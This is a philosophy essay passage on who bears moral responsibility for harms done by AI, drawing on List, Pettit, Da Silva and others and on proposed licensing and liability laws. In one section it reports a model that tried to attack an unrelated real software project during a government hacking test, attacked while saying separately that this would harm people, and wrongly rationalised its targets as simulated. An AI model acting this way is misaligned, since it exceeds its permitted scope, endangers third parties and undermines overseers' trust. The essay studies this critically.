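Being answerable in this sense falls short of being responsible in Pettit's sense, because a driver who took due care is not to blame. Kiener anticipates this objection and replies that once people reliably answer for harm, it is unclear why anyone would still need to blame them, unless an inquiry finds some fault. This is more plausible for the lorry driver's accident than for a deliberate massacre. The commander can explain why she deployed the aircraft, but the families also want to know why it killed men who had surrendered, and she had no reason for that.

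### List's case for the machine

List considers whether the machine itself could bear the missing responsibility. He regards agency as something that different kinds of hardware can support: a brain, a computer or an organisation. A company is then a kind of artificial intelligence built out of people, and the conditions that it has to meet can apply to a machine as well. His 2021 version has three, which correspond closely to Pettit's:

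| Condition | Counterpart in Pettit's account | Does the weapon meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency: it can judge what is right or wrong and respond to those judgments | Normative significance, and the understanding that belongs to judgmental capacity | Unclear: it had reasons, but perhaps no idea of wrongness |
| Knowledge: it has the information needed to assess its options, or reasonable access to it | The evidence that belongs to judgmental capacity | Yes: it knew the situation and the likely consequences |
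| Control: it has the control needed to choose between its options | Control | Unclear: it chose its target, but perhaps no moral judgment could have stopped it |

Sparrow leaves open whether the weapon could have recognised that killing surrendering soldiers is wrong and held back for that reason. If it could not, it was no more responsible than an animal or a small child, however well it flew. If it could, List sees no reason to excuse it just because it is electronic.

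List argues that responsibility for an AI system's actions need not belong entirely to the people who design, own and operate it. Like Sparrow, he compares these people to parents, who do much to make their children who they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Designers, owners and operators are responsible for how they play their own roles, but List sees no guarantee that their shares will add up to the responsibility a human in the machine's place would have deserved.

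In one respect, the case for separate responsibility is simpler for machines than for groups. Under given procedures, a group's attitudes cannot change unless some member's attitudes do, a relation philosophers call supervenience. This raises the suspicion that the group's judgments are nothing more than its members' judgments, and List and Pettit used their impossibility theorem to answer it. No such relation holds between an AI system and its makers. The engineers' attitudes helped cause the system's attitudes, but a running system can change its assessment of a target while every engineer's beliefs stay the same. List concedes that he has no theorem about AI, but he thinks he does not need one because the suspicion does not arise.

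The argument shows that any judgments a machine makes are its own, but not that the machine is fit to be held responsible for them. A chess program's evaluation of a position does not supervene on its programmer's beliefs either, yet nobody would blame the program for anything. List therefore needs the three conditions as well.

### Punishment and manipulation

Courtenage (2023) observes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that Sparrow's point about punishment would rule out responsibility for companies as well as machines. A company feels nothing when a court fines it or customers boycott it, but people punish companies anyway. Sparrow could reply that a fine on a company can hurt its shareholders and staff, while a penalty on a machine may hurt nobody. A better answer to Sparrow is that Pettit's conditions do not include suffering. Blaming wrongdoers also lets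 them know that they acted badly and gives them a reason to change, and a machine might respond to that without feeling anything. Sparrow's objection still stands for anyone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

Courtenage argues that machines, as people now design them, cannot be responsible because their designers have manipulated them. Suppose a manipulator secretly arranges things so that every option open to a man will hurt his neighbour. The man may still be responsible, since he may do what he wanted to do. But if the manipulator implants the desire to hurt the neighbour, so that the man cannot conceive of choosing anything else, the man is not responsible. Courtenage argues that designers manipulate machines in the second way, because they set the values and goals on which a machine bases its choices. Founders design companies too, but a company makes its choices through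 human members who have free will. He allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were abstract enough to leave it sufficient freedom.

This objection is hard to combine with Matthias's argument. Matthias excuses the makers because they cannot predict what a learning machine will do, and Courtenage excuses the machine because its makers settled what it would value. If the makers' influence is strong and deliberate enough to count as manipulation, they should be blamed as manipulators. If they cannot tell what values the machine will end up with, training looks less like manipulation and more like an upbringing, which no human being chooses either. Both excuses could hold only if the makers fixed the machine's values without being able to foresee them. Training could have that result, and the makers would then be to blame for carelessness at most, which would leave a real gap.

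List notes that Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that neither robots nor collective agents can be morally responsible. Someone who agrees with them can accept the parallel between companies and machines and conclude that neither can be responsible. List's argument gives this person no reason to change their mind, because it starts from the claim that groups can be responsible. Support for that claim has to come from examples like the Herald.

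### Language models and the question of control

Companies can answer for themselves because they have people to speak for them. A reviewer of List's paper suggested that this may be the only reason companies are conversable. If so, companies are poor evidence that a machine could be conversable, since a machine has no members to speak for it. List replied that conversability, like agency, can be produced in more than one way, but he did not claim in 2021 that any truly conversable AI system existed.

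Pettit had been more definite in *Responsibility Incorporated*, where he wrote that judging propositions "lies beyond the reach of nonhuman animals and artifacts". Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, put this in question. A user can ask one whether a plan is unfair, object to its answer and get a revised verdict with reasons. Pettit required little more than this of companies. A sceptic may renew the reviewer's objection by saying that a language model produces the words of a judgment without judging anything, whereas a company's members really do judge. The sceptic then has to explain what is missing from a system that gives and responds to reasons without having any members.

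It is less clear whether the judgments a model expresses guide what it does. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, which gave it more freedom than it has with ordinary users.

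*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other models showed the same inconsistency to a lesser degree.

This suggests a lack of control but does not prove it, because people also act against their own judgment. A man who knows he should not drive home drunk, and says so when asked, may still do it, and others rightly blame him. He can lapse and still have control in Pettit's sense, which is a general capacity. Failures in one kind of task are some evidence that the model's capacity is weak. To show that it is missing, researchers would also need to know how the model behaves elsewhere, and how often it refrains from an act because it judges the act wrong.

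The fault may also lie in the model's judgment. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently did not reason about harm at all while attacking. At other times it stated, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated, a pattern the researchers call "motivated reasoning". People who talk themselves into a convenient falsehood are usually still blamed, because they had access to the truth. The model's answers to direct questions suggest that it could often assess the same evidence correctly.

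Järviniemi and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model's training carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. The model would then resemble a company with an ethics committee whose sound opinions never reach the people running its ships. Such a company can make moral judgments but does not act on them, so it meets only half of List's condition of moral agency. Researchers could investigate this by interrupting a model in the middle of a harmful task and asking whether it should continue. If the model reliably stopped after answering No, it would have the capacity for control and would have failed to use it earlier. If it kept answering No and carrying on, that would be much better evidence that it lacked control.

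## A licensing rule for high-stakes AI: making machines and organisations fit to be held responsible

An agent like Mythos 5 may have some of the capacities that responsibility requires and lack others, as many badly run organisations do. Pettit's developmental rationale supports sometimes blaming such agents anyway, because holding an agent responsible before it has all of these capacities can help it acquire the rest.

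Pettit's model is the way parents raise children. Parents who go away for the weekend may tell their teenage son that they will hold him responsible for whatever happens at his party, knowing that he may not be able to manage it. But if he expects reproach, he has a reason to think ahead about whom to invite and when to send people home, and by doing so he becomes able to manage a party. Pettit applies the same reasoning to nations, which he regards as only embryonic group agents. Blaming a people for a war that its government started gives its members a reason to build checks on the next government.

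Blame develops an agent only if the agent can take in the criticism and change how it decides. Deterrence doesn't require this. A fine deters by making the harmful option more expensive, and an electric fence deters a cow that understands nothing about trespass. Pettit treats developmental blame as a form of regulation because its rationale doesn't depend on the agent already deserving the blame. The teenager may therefore get more blame than is fair. That unfairness is minor in a family, but much more serious for citizens who suffer sanctions because of a government they could not control.

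Pettit worried that people might incorporate to escape blame. An organisation that could not judge its options would have an excuse of its own, so he concluded that society should not let a group incorporate without that ability.

### List's two licences

List turns this conclusion into a licensing rule, under which regulators would allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. To get its corporate status and operating licence, an applicant would have to show that it can make moral judgments, obtain the information those judgments require and act on them. Regulators could also require applicants to have enough assets or insurance to pay fines and compensation.

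His second rule is that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible for what the system does. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes. The rule aims to stop people from handing a risky decision to a machine and then escaping liability because "the algorithm did it".

To satisfy the first option, engineers would have to build moral agency into the system. List gives the example of a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and damage a parked vehicle's mirror. Nobody can anticipate every such situation, so the car has to judge for itself. Engineers could program moral constraints into it, which makes its behaviour easier to check beforehand, but moral philosophers have found it extremely hard to write morality down as a set of rules. Engineers could instead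 train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may reproduce human judgment better but is harder to verify. Developers shape the conduct of today's language models mostly by training, so an inspector who relied on Mythos 5's answers to moral questions could have formed too favourable a view of how it would act.

List also supports Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it logs what the system sensed and the system's internal state, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision after an accident. This can help them find out which people or organisations were at fault, though it doesn't make the machine itself more responsible.

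Where an AI system cannot be made a moral agent, List would fall back on strict liability, as in the food industry. The owner or operator would pay for any harm the system did, even if they had not been careless. He expects this to encourage safer systems and lead owners to buy insurance. But he is not entirely comfortable with it, and says society should still ask whether a machine with no moral agency at all should ever make high-stakes decisions.

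The law might close the gap in legal liability even if the machine is not a moral agent. A reviewer of List's paper pointed out that negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard. A court could find that a machine had acted unreasonably and hold its deployer liable, much as employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. List acknowledges the suggestion but does not develop it.

None of these arrangements transfers blame. A legal representative may be a responsible adult and still have had no control over what the machine did, and signing a licence does not change that. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people can take responsibility for harm done by AI simply by performing a speech act. A declaration can plausibly create a duty to explain and compensate, as a promise creates a duty to perform. But whether someone deserves blame depends on what they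 did or failed to do before the harm occurred. A licence could affect that by giving the representative real powers, such as access to the recorder and authority to switch the system off. A representative who then ignored a warning would deserve blame in addition to owing compensation.

### Who would learn from the blame?

List connects the developmental rationale with his rule for organisations. Whether the rationale also supports blaming machines depends on whether they can learn from criticism. Blame can improve an agent only if the agent can connect the criticism with what it did, keep the lesson and apply it next time, as the teenager can.

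A language model can do the first part. But the parameters that determine its behaviour usually don't change when the conversation ends, so the next user meets the same tendencies unless the product saves notes or the developer retrains the model. Retraining can change those tendencies whether or not the model accepts the criticism. List distinguishes reasoning with an agent from merely acting on it causally, and much retraining looks causal in this sense. Training a model on explanations of why an act was wrong might come closer to moral education, but the developer would still have to decide to do it.

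The firm that trains or deploys the model is a better candidate for being held responsible. It keeps records, employs people who can read complaints, and can change the training or withdraw the product. To respond well to blame, it also needs a route for complaints to reach someone with the authority to act on them. Townsend Thoresen had such a route, but its managers dismissed the warnings that reached them.

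If customers and courts blamed the machine first, the firm would have less reason to repair its own procedures, and Pettit's loophole would reopen with a machine in place of a company. The developmental rationale therefore supports blaming firms now, and would support blaming a machine only if the machine could apply what it learned from one case to the next.

### Da Silva's objections

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022), Da Silva rejects both halves of List's rule for AI. He argues that moral agency is too much to require. Even the best hospitals misdiagnose patients and injure some of them by mistake. A diagnostic system that did better would be worth having even if it could not tell right from wrong, and regulators could test it and take it off the market if it proved dangerous. He also writes that AI able to reason at all is still largely conceptual, which is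 no longer true. His main point doesn't depend on that, because patients need accuracy from a system that reads scans.

List's rule would not ban such a system if a legal representative accepted responsibility for it. Da Silva objects that this undermines the purpose of the rule. List wanted to assign responsibility to those who really bear it, but where nobody bears it in full, the rule would make someone bear more than their share. For example, when a medical system goes on learning after its sale, its programmers lose contact with it, the hospital cannot catch every change, and nobody controls it as a board controls a company. Since society at large benefits from the system, Da Silva thinks it unfair to place the whole burden on people who are not fully responsible. The unfairness would grow with the harm, and a mistaken military strike could do far more damage than the food-safety failures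 that strict liability already covers.

One reply is that a developer who accepts liability in return for a licence has agreed to the terms. Da Silva answers that regulators would still have to identify someone who could fairly be asked to agree. The most plausible candidates he can find have already agreed to be responsible for a company, and would answer for its AI along with everything else it produces. In that case they are responsible for the AI through corporate responsibility alone, and there is no separate rule for AI. The company that developed the AI would probably also hold any compensation fund, since a machine that is not a legal person is unlikely to hold one.

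He is persuasive about where responsibility ends up, but less so about fairness. Making a firm pay does not mean blaming it, and the firm can build the expected cost of accidents into its prices so that the customers who benefit from the system share it. The complaint about fairness is stronger for a small developer who gives software away and so has no customers to charge.

For medical AI, Da Silva himself suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without making anyone liable. If every firm paid the same premium, a careless one could save money by testing less, so premiums would have to reflect each firm's record. Under either insurance or strict liability, a family still wouldn't know who was to blame. Da Silva wrote in his 2024 overview that responsibility gaps are troubling because moral responsibility, rather than mere legal liability, is missing, so a gap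 can remain even when a machine is fully insured.

### The organisation behind the machine

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, also traces the problem back to people and organisations. He argues that AI responsibility gaps reduce to one of two older problems, depending on how one understands AI's agency. On an individualist view, the gaps are cases of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. The alternative is to give up the focus on individuals and accept that collective agents can be responsible.

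The autonomous weapon shows how much the second option can add. Suppose again that it attacks surrendering troops on one mission in 10,000. A commander who sends it once takes a tiny risk, but an army that flies 30,000 such missions should expect about three massacres. If the missions are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95%. The army's policy therefore makes a massacre nearly certain, whoever is in command. If the army could have used a safer weapon, or used this one less, it deserves far more blame than any single commander. If human pilots would have committed more massacres, the policy may have been right, and part of the gap remains.

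An army has a chain of command and can form a policy, but many AI systems have no single organisation behind them. One company trains the model, another builds it into a product, a hospital buys the product and a doctor relies on it. These parties have no common procedure for reaching judgments, so by List's definition they do not form a group agent. This is one reason to take seriously Isaac Taylor's conclusion in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that appeals to collective responsibility will do little to fill the gap. Taylor finds that the existing models of collective responsibility either do not apply to AI or yield a kind of responsibility that does not remove the problems of having nobody responsible.

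Wood (2024) replied that one or more humans will almost always be plainly responsible for the decision to deploy "autonomous" weapons and for everything that follows. He is right that somebody decides to deploy the weapon, but he overstates how much follows from that, because the commander's small share of the blame does not cover the whole massacre.

### Groups with human and AI members

Organisations are also beginning to use AI agents in jobs that employees used to do. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox asks whether a group made up of humans and AI agents can be blamed at all. He starts from the British infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk of infection. Many of the people involved may have been only slightly to blame, and he thinks only the state was fully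 culpable. He then imagines a future Boeing where AI agents work as engineers, managers and quality inspectors.

Storrs-Fox holds that an agent can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A company made up of humans gets that grasp from its members. He doubts that current or near-future AI systems have it, but a company that replaced some of its members with AI could still get it from the remaining humans. To be culpable for a particular action, the company must also have been able to apply its moral grasp to that action, and he argues that this requires humans to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. If AI inspectors cancelled a safety check and no human could have known, the company would not be culpable for cancelling it. It could still be to blame for setting up its inspections that way, provided that humans made the arrangement.

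Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group agent of their own that could be blamed. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, have no goals or decisions as a group, because only the larger organisation coordinates them. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents would not turn the left-handed ones into a group agent.

He would often require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups, so that the group can be held responsible for what they do. Regulators would have to impose this requirement, because without it, on his account, a firm could reduce what it can be blamed for by having fewer humans take part in its decisions. Regulators would also have to check that the humans can do their part, since authority is not enough without information, which the Herald's captain lacked.

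### The SAFE AI Act draft

In the United States, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties among the Act's provisions for companies that build the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

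List's rule would test whether an agent is fit to be held responsible, while the draft would have officials test whether a model is safe. Officials could therefore pass a harmless model with no moral understanding and fail a dangerous one with excellent moral judgment. The draft's approach is more like what Da Silva prefers, which is for regulators to test products and be able to withdraw them. In form, List's licence is closer to Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

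On liability, the SAFE draft resembles List's fallback. It would make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways the developers did not intend. If an attack like the one Mythos 5 attempted on a software project did damage under this law, the project's maintainer could claim against Anthropic. Blame would be harder to assign, because Anthropic trained the model but AISI ran the test. The draft's civil penalties are a better guide to blame than its liability rule, since a company that breaks a reporting rule has usually failed to do something it could have done.

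A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rules out List's first option. Under the bill, an AI model "cannot bear legal responsibility" and a defendant cannot plead that the model acted autonomously. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill would also void contracts that force others, such as customers, to cover a developer's losses. It settles whom a victim can sue, and someone who believes that machines may one day deserve blame could still support it. States could pass such a law alongside the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors describe as a floor for state protections.

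The SAFE draft could also help make AI companies fitter to be held responsible. Incident reports and resident evaluators would make it harder for a company to say it did not know about a danger. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which might put people where Storrs-Fox thinks a mixed group needs them. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.
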